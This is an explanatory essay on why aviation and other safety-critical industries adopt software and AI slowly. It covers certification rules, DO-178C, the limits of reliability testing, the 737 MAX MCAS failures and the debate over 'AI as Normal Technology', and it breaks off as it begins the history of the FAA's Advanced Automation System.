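# Why aviation and other safety-critical industries resist rapid change by software companies

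## How aviation approves aircraft and software

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or seriously injure people. Examples include aircraft controls, nuclear reactors, railway signals and hospital ventilators. In industries that depend on such systems, a regulator usually has to approve a product before anyone may use it, and the service has to keep running while its equipment changes. Software and computing companies have entered several of these industries expecting to transform them within a few years, but most have taken much longer and some have given up. Many of the cases come from commercial aviation, whose approval system is old, detailed and largely public.

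This system is also behind commercial aviation's remarkable safety record. The National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), put the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Anyone introducing a new aviation product has to show in advance that it will not noticeably raise this risk.

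### Approval of the design, the factory and the airline

Certification is a regulator's formal finding, before use, that a product or an operator meets the safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes these findings in the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) shares the work with the national authorities of EU member states.

An aircraft design needs a type certificate. To get one, the manufacturer shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets published rules, which for large airliners are Part 25 of the US aviation regulations or its European counterpart, CS-25. The factory needs a separate approval, called a production certificate in the United States, to show that it can build aircraft that match the design. Each finished aircraft then receives an airworthiness certificate. To carry passengers or goods for payment,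 a company needs an operating certificate, and must satisfy the regulator about its manuals, pilot training, maintenance, flight planning and management. EASA issues European type certificates, while national authorities issue most of the operating certificates.

None of these approvals replaces another. A start-up with a certified aircraft cannot sell tickets until it or a partner holds an operating certificate, and even an airline with fifty years of good service cannot carry passengers in an aircraft whose design has no type certificate.

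In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), the computer scientist John Rushby explains that at the start of a design project, the regulator consults the manufacturer and settles which rules apply. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show that it meets them. If the design has a novel feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. A manufacturer that wants to sell abroad also needs foreign authorities to validate its certificate. Where American and European rules differ, it must meet both or negotiate an exception to one.

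The rules change slowly. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the rules on how manufacturers analyse failures, began with a task the agency gave an advisory committee in 2006. The committee's working group finished in May 2010. EASA adopted the group's recommendations in January 2020, and the FAA followed in August 2024.

Changes to an approved aircraft also go through the regulator. The holder of the type certificate applies to amend it, while anyone else, such as a firm that wants to install new electronics, applies for a supplemental type certificate. The applicant must at least work out how the change affects the existing safety assessment. According to the FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the result can range from a simple statement that the old assessment still holds to a new plan for showing compliance. If the original manufacturer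 will not release its proprietary data, an outside applicant may have to recreate the analysis for every part that the change affects.

Large redesigns of old aircraft can stay on the old certificate. In principle the regulator applies current rules to any significant changes, but it allows exceptions where compliance would be impractical or add little to safety.

### From a function to a permitted failure rate

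Safety analysis starts from a list of the functions the aircraft's systems perform, such as steering, braking, measuring airspeed and keeping the cabin at pressure. For each function, engineers work out what would happen if it stopped, worked wrongly, or operated when it wasn't wanted. Rushby notes that wrong or unwanted operation is often more serious than losing the function. The engineers then trace the effect on the aircraft, passengers and crew, and give the failure one of five hazard classifications.

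The classification determines how rare the failure must be. For software, it also determines the design assurance level, a grade from A (strictest) to E that sets how rigorously the developer must build and check the program. The rates below are the FAA's, and the levels come from DO-178C, the industry's software standard.

| Hazard classification | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
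|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less (one in a billion) | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or higher workload, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller margins or higher workload | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
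| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

Catastrophic failures carry an extra condition. No single failure may cause one, however improbable that single failure is.

If an automatic system that detects and puts out fires in the cargo hold fails, the aircraft is in danger only if a fire also starts. The FAA therefore asks that any single failure disabling the system meet at least the criteria for a major failure, which means no more than about one such loss in 100,000 flight hours and level C for the software involved. Engineers must also consider hazards the system itself creates, such as a false alarm over the ocean, which could lead the crew to make an emergency diversion in a healthy aircraft.

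The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That gave a target of one in ten million hours for all systems together. Checking every possible hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gave each a target of one in a billion hours.

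The assumptions behind this failure rate were rough, but the figure has held up reasonably well. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of ever suffering a given failure. They thought the required rate was reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems.

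For hardware, engineers reach such numbers by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a backup part has an undetected fault one-thousandth of the time, and the main part fails once in a million hours. If the two failures are independent, the main part will fail while the backup is broken about once in a billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for software, because two computers that run the same program share every bug in it.

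The analysis can also count on the pilots to respond correctly to a failure. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error, so the analyst generally either assumes a correct response or gives no credit for one. The analyst may assume a correct response if the crew can recognise the failure and the necessary action does not overload them.

### Software under DO-178C

Regulators approve aircraft software only as part of an aircraft or an engine. The usual route to approval is DO-178C, a standard that the American standards body RTCA publishes jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) dates the first edition to 1982 and a complete rewrite to 1992. The committee that wrote the current edition met from 2005 to 2011 and was told to keep it compatible with the 1992 text where possible. Manufacturers may propose another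 method. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), those that choose DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the level assigned to their software.

Most of those objectives concern how people work and the evidence they produce. Developers derive the software's requirements from those of the whole system, then write more detailed requirements and a design, then code. At each step they record which item came from which. This practice, called traceability, lets a reviewer find the requirement behind any piece of code and the tests that check any requirement. At the higher levels, people independent of the developers must do some of the checking. Rushby counts 66 objectives for level A in the 1992 edition, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D.

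Testing also gets stricter with the level. *DO-178C Guidance*, from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, describes the progression. At level D, the tests must cover every requirement. At level C, they must also include abnormal inputs and execute every statement in the code. At level B, they must also make every decision in the program go each way at least once. Level A adds a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage.

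Suppose a program acts only when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. This last criterion requires tests showing that each condition, by itself, changes what the program does. The three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and three with exactly one of them false. Rushby points out two less obvious benefits. Testers write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so the requirements have to be nearly as detailed as the code. The tests also expose any code that no requirement accounts for.

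What all this work establishes is that the program matches its requirements. It does not establish that the requirements were wise. Holloway and Graydon, who reconstructed the argument implicit in the standard, observed that DO-178C relies at its foundation on a separate safety process and on the system requirements that developers receive. (Machine-learned software fits the scheme badly because, as Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, explains, its only specification may be a large set of examples.)

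### Why testing alone cannot prove one failure in a billion hours

Running the software and counting the failures would take too many hours to replace the paperwork, though it may seem like the better method.

If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, testers usually take the highest believable failure rate to be the one that would give such a run only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = −ln 0.05, which is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

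A thousand hours of testing without a failure support a claim of fewer than about three failures per thousand hours, which is useless for an airliner. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure.

On one computer that is some 340,000 years. The world's airlines have very roughly 30,000 aircraft. At 3,000 hours a year each, the figure Rushby uses in a similar calculation, they fly about 90 million hours a year between them. Every airliner in the world would have to carry the program, unchanged and without one failure, for more than thirty years. Anyone who fixed or improved it along the way would, strictly speaking, have to start counting again. (Driverless cars face the same arithmetic in miles.)

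Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long such testing would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example uses a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Testing ten copies would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies would take about 114 years.

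Butler and Finelli also looked for a way around this problem. A program fails less often as testers find and fix bugs, and statistical models can project that improvement forward. They applied one to six programs from an earlier experiment, generously assuming that the trend would continue perfectly. Finding the last bug that testers had to remove before the model predicted an acceptable failure rate would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Running tests faster than real time helps with slow systems, but a flight control computer takes in ten or more inputs a second, and someone has to know the correct output for each one.

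Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some period without failing should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. To be much more confident than that, the observer must already have had good reason to trust the program, so Littlewood and Strigini examined possible reasons. Even if a development method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion of the method should still expect a one-in-twelve chance that the next project falls short. Separate teams can write separate versions of the same program, but their versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

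*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a short sequel by the same two researchers, found that their basic message still held. Cheap computing had made it possible to simulate enormous amounts of testing, but the doubt had shifted to whether one could trust the simulator and the program that checked the results.

DO-178C does not require a measured failure rate, and engineers disagree about whether this is sensible or evasive. Some defend the omission because nobody could demonstrate the rate anyway. Littlewood and Strigini object that regulators who demand a very low probability of failure, and then accept evidence that cannot show it, are hiding how uncertain they are. They would rather state the uncertainty openly, for instance as a probability that the program has no faults. Rushby also finds it unclear why more evidence of correctness should lead to a lower failure rate, but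 he judges from the record that the standard works.

He attributes that to several features of the industry. Accident investigators are thorough, and their findings go into the next set of rules. New generations of aircraft arrive only every ten or twenty years, and all passenger aircraft are basically similar. The few companies that build aircraft systems have mostly done so for a long time. Hardly any of this is in the text of DO-178C, so a technology entrant, meaning a company whose experience lies in software or computing, can adopt the standard and still lack much of what has made it work.

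Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, present the one-in-a-billion figure as proof that regulators can set and verify quantitative safety thresholds for complex systems, and they want something similar for AI. That seems fair for hardware, but for aircraft software the figure determines how much work the developer has to do, and no one has verified in advance that any complex program meets it.

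### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 received its type certificate in 1967. In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to that certificate, with exceptions from some newer rules, including parts of the rule on cockpit alerts. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose was already high, the engine housings produced extra lift, and the pilot needed less force than the rules require to pull the nose higher.

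Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. It activated when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too large.

The first version of MCAS activated only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre. It needed both angle-of-attack and acceleration signals, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the acceleration signal, which was no use as a trigger at low speeds. A high reading from a single sensor, a small vane on the side of the nose, could then activate MCAS. It stopped when the pilot used the trim switches to turn the stabiliser back, but could start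 again five seconds after the pilot released them if the vane still gave a high reading.

In its safety assessment, Boeing rated unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure. A major failure is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, and the rule that no single fault may cause a failure applies only to catastrophic failures. Under these rules, MCAS could therefore rely on one sensor.

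Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would notice the unwanted movement immediately, pull back on the control column, trim the aircraft and, if the movement continued, follow a checklist they already knew for a runaway stabiliser. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, examined these assumptions in September 2019. Boeing had simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the broken sensor that caused it. In a real aircraft, a false reading from the vane also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and sets off alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crew has to deal with several apparent emergencies at the same time. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, where the guidelines assumed about four, and had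 judged the result catastrophic.

The regulator did not catch this in part because Boeing did much of the checking itself. The FAA has long appointed employees of manufacturers to make findings on its behalf. Rushby, writing years before the MAX, acknowledged that this looks like a fox guarding a henhouse, but thought there was a case for it because insiders know their systems better than outsiders could and the FAA gets far more people to do the work. By the time of the MAX, the agency had delegated these powers to Boeing as an organisation. Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees exercised them, supervised by an FAA office of a few dozen people.

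FAA engineers knew that MCAS existed but had incomplete information about the more powerful version. Boeing also asked the FAA officials responsible for pilot training for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed without knowing that the system now worked at low speed. In a settlement with US prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. A jury later acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

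On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser checklist, and Boeing began work on new software. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the aircraft kept flying. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, again after a false reading from one vane, killing 157 people.

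Some pilots put much of the blame on the crews, with some reason. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric power to the stabiliser, as the checklist directs, and landed safely. But they had a third pilot in the cockpit who was free to watch and think. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser back by hand, and when they restored the power MCAS acted again. Indonesian investigators listed the design, poor maintenance and the crew's handling among the causes of the first crash. But a safety assessment has to allow for ordinary pilots on a bad day, and this one assumed that pilots would perform better than that.

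The MCAS software did what Boeing had specified. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error, and Levy and Perl still write in 2026 that no recorded airliner crash comes from a failure of software developed under DO-178. This remains true if software failure means only a failure to meet requirements. A higher design assurance level would have brought more reviews and tests, but nearly all would have confirmed that the program moved the stabiliser as intended. The mistake was in the hazard rating and the assumptions about pilots behind it. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), then in force, no single failure should prevent continued safe flight and landing. A rating of catastrophic would have forced Boeing to give MCAS a second source of information.

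Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, and EASA in January 2021. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack vanes and shuts itself off when they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle rises too far, and it can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. Pilots must train for the failure in a simulator.

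Congress also changed the process through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which obliges manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency a say over which of their employees may act on its behalf. The act also influenced the FAA's guidance on hazard analysis, and the 2024 edition puts new emphasis on documenting how systems fail and how quickly pilots respond. Where a crew might not recognise a failure and react in time, the manufacturer should now work out the consequences and decide which tasks or systems to change. The FAA still does not think anyone can quantify pilot error, so specialists must judge whether a crew would cope, using simulator or flight tests in complex cases.

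## The argument that safety-critical industries change slowly, and its critics

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the slowness of safety-critical industries part of a broader argument about AI. The essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades, and most slowly in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

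"AI as Normal Technology" separates invention, which produces new AI methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into usable products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of its use through an industry or a society, and it may require companies to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. Faster invention does little by itself to speed up the other three. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around the production line.

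### How safety limits learning

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on high-stakes uses comes from their earlier list of about fifty applications that predict what will happen to individual people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to anticipate in testing all the conditions in which it will be used. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, for example, did well in internal tests but badly in hospitals. The list is fairly weak evidence about aircraft or power stations. Courts and insurers may also keep using simple models because, on data about people's lives, complicated ones often predict hardly any better.

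Their stronger point is that safety slows the process by which a system improves. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself, and losing games did no harm. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle. A better car could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the car again. That took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the one before.

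The time needed to build a safety record depends heavily on how much a system's use may grow at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer needs 30 million hours without a failure, which would support a claim of fewer than about one failure in ten million hours. The world's airliners fly 30 million hours in roughly four months. A hypothetical new system that runs for 1,000 hours in its first year would pass 30 million hours a year in its sixth year if its use may grow tenfold annually, but not until its sixteenth if its use may only double. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that the developer never changes the system between steps.

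The pace of change therefore depends heavily on how much wider use a round of good results can justify, and reasonable people disagree about that. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so each industry, and sometimes each company, may have to learn the same things again.

### What Will Hunt heard from the aviation industry

Narayanan and Kapoor write that the aviation industry has held AI to its existing safety standards, mainly because regulators can punish companies that fall short. They cite Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, which the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2020. Hunt interviewed practitioners to find out whether competition over AI was causing a race to the bottom, in which companies cut back on safety to avoid falling behind.

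Hunt found little sign of a race to the bottom. According to a summary by Abhishek Gupta (2020), founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hunt saw something closer to a gentle race to the top, with companies investing in testing and verification without being told to. They were using AI for predictive maintenance, route planning and decision support, but not for flight control. Hunt's preliminary findings suggested that military aviation was even more conservative. Companies also avoided competing on safety claims. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it.

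Hunt found several obstacles to using AI in aviation. Regulators had not settled what would count as a sufficient demonstration of safety. Certification took so long that companies short of cash had to wait years for a return. The 737 MAX had shown that a failure could bring heavy fines, lost contracts and a damaged reputation, and companies could do very little experimenting with a system whose failures kill people. But Hunt also found conditions that favored AI, since narrow margins make airlines want to save money and air traffic control produces large amounts of well-structured data.

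Interviews like these probably make the industry look somewhat better than it is. Hunt published while the MAX was still grounded, when everyone in aviation had reason to stress their caution. The House committee that investigated the MAX listed pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo among the causes of the crashes. That looks much like a race to the bottom, although the software involved was conventional. Hunt also wrote before employees could use AI chatbots on their phones. His finding that AI enters aviation through its less critical jobs should still hold if the hazard classifications described earlier work as they seem designed to.

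### Five explanations and what each predicts

Hunt's list, like most writing on the subject, mixes several causes. The remedy depends on which cause is responsible for a delay. Hiring more regulators, for instance, would shorten some delays but not others.

Evidence about rare failures takes many hours of operation to gather, however helpful the regulator is. Approval adds a further delay, as officials write special conditions, hold meetings and work through a backlog. These two delays are easy to confuse because applicants produce much of their evidence during the approval process. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the regulator was still waiting for test results. If the product was ready and the results were complete, the approval process was the bottleneck.

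Replacing equipment in a service that never closes is also slow because the operator has to run the old and new systems side by side, move staff and data across in stages, and keep a way to switch back if something goes wrong. A hospital or a control centre would face this problem even if the new equipment were thoroughly proven and needed no approval.

Companies have a reason not to go first, because the one that has the first serious accident faces liability and a loss of public trust, while its competitors learn from the accident without suffering either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the more cautious driverless-car companies have also been more successful, and they think caution was part of the reason.

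The remaining explanation is economic. An airline with thin margins may badly want a system that saves money but be unable to afford it. An aircraft bought this year will also probably still be flying in twenty years. An established company or public body that faces little competition may have the money but no pressing reason to spend it. Both situations weaken the incentive to change.

| Main cause of delay | What one would expect to see | What should speed things up |
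|---|---|---|
| Evidence about rare failures | Longer delays for more dangerous functions, even under the same regulator | Many copies running at once, or uses in which a failure does little harm |
| Approval | Finished products waiting, with different waits in different countries | More staff and settled rules at the regulator, or uses that need no approval |
| A service that cannot stop | Slow replacement of core systems even when the technology is proven | A new operator with nothing to replace |
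| Liability and public trust | Programmes that stop after one accident despite a good average record, and companies more cautious than the law requires | A government or insurer that takes on the liability |
| Weak incentives | Slow spread even of office software that has no bearing on safety | Equipment due for replacement, or easier entry for competitors |

Comparing how quickly an industry adopts advisory and automatic systems can help show why it changes slowly. An advisory system recommends an action that a responsible person may accept or reject. It usually needs less evidence and approval than a system that acts by itself, and the person who accepts its advice carries much of the responsibility. If advisory systems spread quickly through an industry while automatic ones do not, the main obstacle is probably evidence, approval or liability. If both stall, the cause is more likely to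 be the difficulty of changing a running service, or a lack of money or motive.

### Regulation as the main obstacle

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the browser company Netscape, agrees that much of the economy resists technology, and he blames governments and the industries they protect. At a 2017 conference, he divided the economy into a fast sector that software was making cheaper and a slow sector that included health care, education, construction and government (Fortune, 2023). In March 2023 he applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*.

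Andreessen starts from a chart of inflation-adjusted prices in about a dozen industries. Prices have fallen and quality has risen in lightly regulated industries, such as television manufacturing, while prices have climbed in health care, education and housing. He attributes the difference to monopolies, cartels, occupational licensing and regulators captured by the companies they regulate, and he concludes that AI is "already illegal for most of the economy". Regulated industries take up a growing share of all spending because they get more expensive while the others get cheaper. Andreessen therefore thinks AI cannot raise overall unemployment, even if it could do the work.

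The chart does not establish the cause. The price of labour-intensive services tends to rise with or without regulation. As factories become more productive, they pay higher wages, and schools and hospitals have to match those wages to keep their staff, even though a teacher or a nurse can't serve many more people than before. William Baumol described this effect, now called cost disease, in the 1960s.

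Air travel is a good test because it had two kinds of regulation. Until 1978 the US government controlled airlines' routes and fares as well as their safety. Congress then abolished most of the route and fare controls but kept the safety rules. Over the following decades, fares fell substantially after inflation and flying became safer. This supports Andreessen's point about protected incumbents. It also shows that fares can fall and airlines can compete vigorously under strict certification, so a reformer who wants cheaper services should ask which rules keep prices high.

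Regulators also affect the pace of learning, because they often decide how quickly a trial may grow. Limiting growth to twofold rather than tenfold makes the wait much longer, and an overly cautious regulator can cause deaths by delaying something safer than what people use now. But relaxing a rule produces evidence only if somebody then runs the system and records what happens, and the people exposed to it bear the risk in the meantime.

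Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this criticism. Their 2025 essay acknowledged credible concerns that the rules for high-risk AI had already become too burdensome. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan criticised people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They gave the example of resistance to driverless cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. They also want researchers to ask how clinical trials could be made faster if AI speeds up drug discovery and trials become the bottleneck. This brings them closer to Andreessen than their reputation suggests, although he describes the slow industries mainly as a racket and they regard institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform.

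### Whether more capable AI will break the pattern

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, criticized the argument more directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its contributors, including the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones would set the pace of adoption. A hospital might spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but they cited a study which found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving the hospital. Language models are so general and so easy to talk to that a worker can start using one without a procurement process.

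This difference from earlier technologies probably matters a great deal in medicine and law, but it matters less in a cockpit. A doctor can check a treatment plan with a chatbot on a phone, but a pilot cannot install new flight software before departure. Informal use should therefore spread quickly wherever one person can consult a chatbot and still make the decision, even in industries whose core systems hardly change.

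Narayanan and Kapoor responded to some of these figures in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% in 2023. The gap between 12% and 76% is too wide for both surveys to be measuring the same behaviour, and both sets of figures are now old. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think even the second opinions are reckless, because unreliable software can still be good at catching errors, and because malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation discourage doctors from handing over the decision itself.

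The critics also dispute the claim that learning must be slow. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the decades that driverless cars needed may only show that past AI learned inefficiently from data. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to expect future AI to keep learning less efficiently than people, or to stop improving once it matches them.

This may well be right about learning to drive, but a regulator also has to know how often the driver will fail. The number of failure-free hours needed to support a given failure rate is the same whether the system learned in a week or in twenty years. People accept new teenage drivers because they have a century's experience of them and because a bad one crashes only one car, whereas a software flaw is in every vehicle that runs the software. Faster learning still removes one source of delay, because a developer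 who needs fewer rounds of improvement can settle on a final version sooner and start counting its failure-free hours.

More capable AI could also help by cutting the cost of the paperwork and testing that DO-178C requires, and by making mathematical proofs about software more practical, though neither side says much about this. It would be harder to find errors in the requirements themselves, such as those in Boeing's requirements for MCAS.

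The AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially those that involve building robots or refitting factories. It doubts that the barriers will last, partly because advanced AI could help people deal with bureaucracy. Its forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, so airlines and hospitals could lag for years without making the forecast wrong.

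*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) goes further, arguing that electricity is the wrong comparison because earlier technologies assisted human thought, while AI imitates it. It treats slow adoption as evidence about institutions, but as very little evidence about AI. It says Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion" without being right that AI is normal. A reader can therefore accept most of the essay and still expect airlines to adopt AI slowly.

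In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point, saying that the two sides would only talk past each other. They argued that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. They also expect little from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, because the main obstacles to deployment lie outside the software. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. In July 2026, Narayanan argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

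Kapoor and Narayanan's theory is hard to test because no laboratory breakthrough can count against it, and they acknowledge that their core claim can look almost tautological. Their narrower prediction, that AI will spread slowly in high-consequence tasks, is easier to check. It would be wrong if advanced AI moved into such tasks within a few years of becoming able to do them, without an unusual number of accidents. The prediction applies only to organisations that have to answer for the results. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that an attacker who uses AI to cause harm can skip slow organisational adoption.

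### Forecasts that were too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared eighteen months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Most of the forecasts, including his own, had been too cautious. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had passed that by July.

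If forecasters were so wrong about AI in general, they may also be wrong about its spread through hospitals and airports. The mathematics results are only indirect evidence for this. They are a good reason to distrust anyone who says AI will be unable to do a particular job, but they don't show whether a regulator will approve it for that job. Revenue is more direct evidence, since somebody has to pay for the product. But AI revenue also rises when software companies spend more on coding tools, even if airlines change nothing in their cockpits.

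Todd also scored forecasts about AI use. Most forecasters had expected workers to be using AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. That is more than 40% above the forecast, a substantial miss, but it is much smaller than the one on mathematics and within Todd's own range. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

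So the errors were largest for what AI can do, smaller for how much people use it, and so far absent for its effects on the whole economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework would predict that pattern. A sceptic could reply that use and economic effects have not caught up yet, which is also true, and eighteen months is too short to settle the matter.

### How much each industry uses AI

The best American figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers the whole economy and appears every two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between 17% and 20% of businesses were using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months.

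A business counts as a user if it used AI in any of its functions in the previous two weeks, so one employee who drafts an advertisement with a chatbot may be enough. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). Use by that narrower definition was around 9% in mid-2025, and some of the apparent jump since then must come from the new question.

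Counting businesses also gives a corner shop the same weight as an airline. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used it.

Information and finance businesses are well ahead of other industries in using AI. According to Your AI Reference (2026), a website that summarised the Census figures for the spring, 39.7% of information businesses and 33.9% of finance businesses use it, compared with 19.8% of all businesses. The North Carolina Department of Commerce analysed the national data for the preceding winter and found that professional services and education were also near the top, manufacturing was in the lower half, and agriculture, transportation and construction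 lagged. Surveys of workers show a broadly similar pattern. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), people in finance and professional services are the most likely to use generative AI at work, ahead of those in health care, manufacturing and retail, though use has grown fastest in manufacturing.

These figures fit poorly with the idea that regulation alone keeps technology out. Finance is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the country, and education is on Andreessen's list of slow sectors, yet both are among the leaders. Much of the work in all the leading industries is reading and writing. Andreessen could fairly reply that using a chatbot does not by itself make a degree cheaper.

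The surveys are also weak evidence that safety is the obstacle. Transportation lags, but it includes thousands of small trucking firms. Farms lag too, even in work such as bookkeeping that needs no safety certification. The surveys also combine an airline's marketing department with its flight operations. Transportation could show high AI use even if there were no AI in the cockpit, and a low figure might only reflect that truck drivers write few reports. Finding out how AI spreads through safety-critical work requires looking at particular systems and the people who tried to introduce them.

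## IBM and the replacement of America's air traffic control computers

The Advanced Automation System (AAS) is probably the best documented attempt to replace a large safety-critical computer system all at once. In 1981 the FAA, which runs the US air traffic control service as well as regulating aviation, began a programme to modernise its ageing equipment. AAS was the main part of that programme, and was meant to replace the computers, software and controllers' workstations in almost every US facility. The FAA broke the project up in 1994, after spending about $2.6 billion, and is still trying to replace much of the same equipment.

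### What IBM agreed to build

American controllers work in three kinds of facility. Airport towers direct aircraft on the ground and near the runways, terminal facilities handle them within 20 to 30 miles of an airport, and en route centres handle them for the rest of the flight. AAS was meant to re-equip all three and let the FAA merge more than 230 terminal and en route facilities into 23.

The FAA spent about $700 million on a design competition between IBM and Hughes Aircraft before giving IBM the contract in July 1988. IBM had supplied the computers that the en route centres already used, so inexperience with air traffic control is a poor explanation for what followed.

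The system had five parts.

| Part | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
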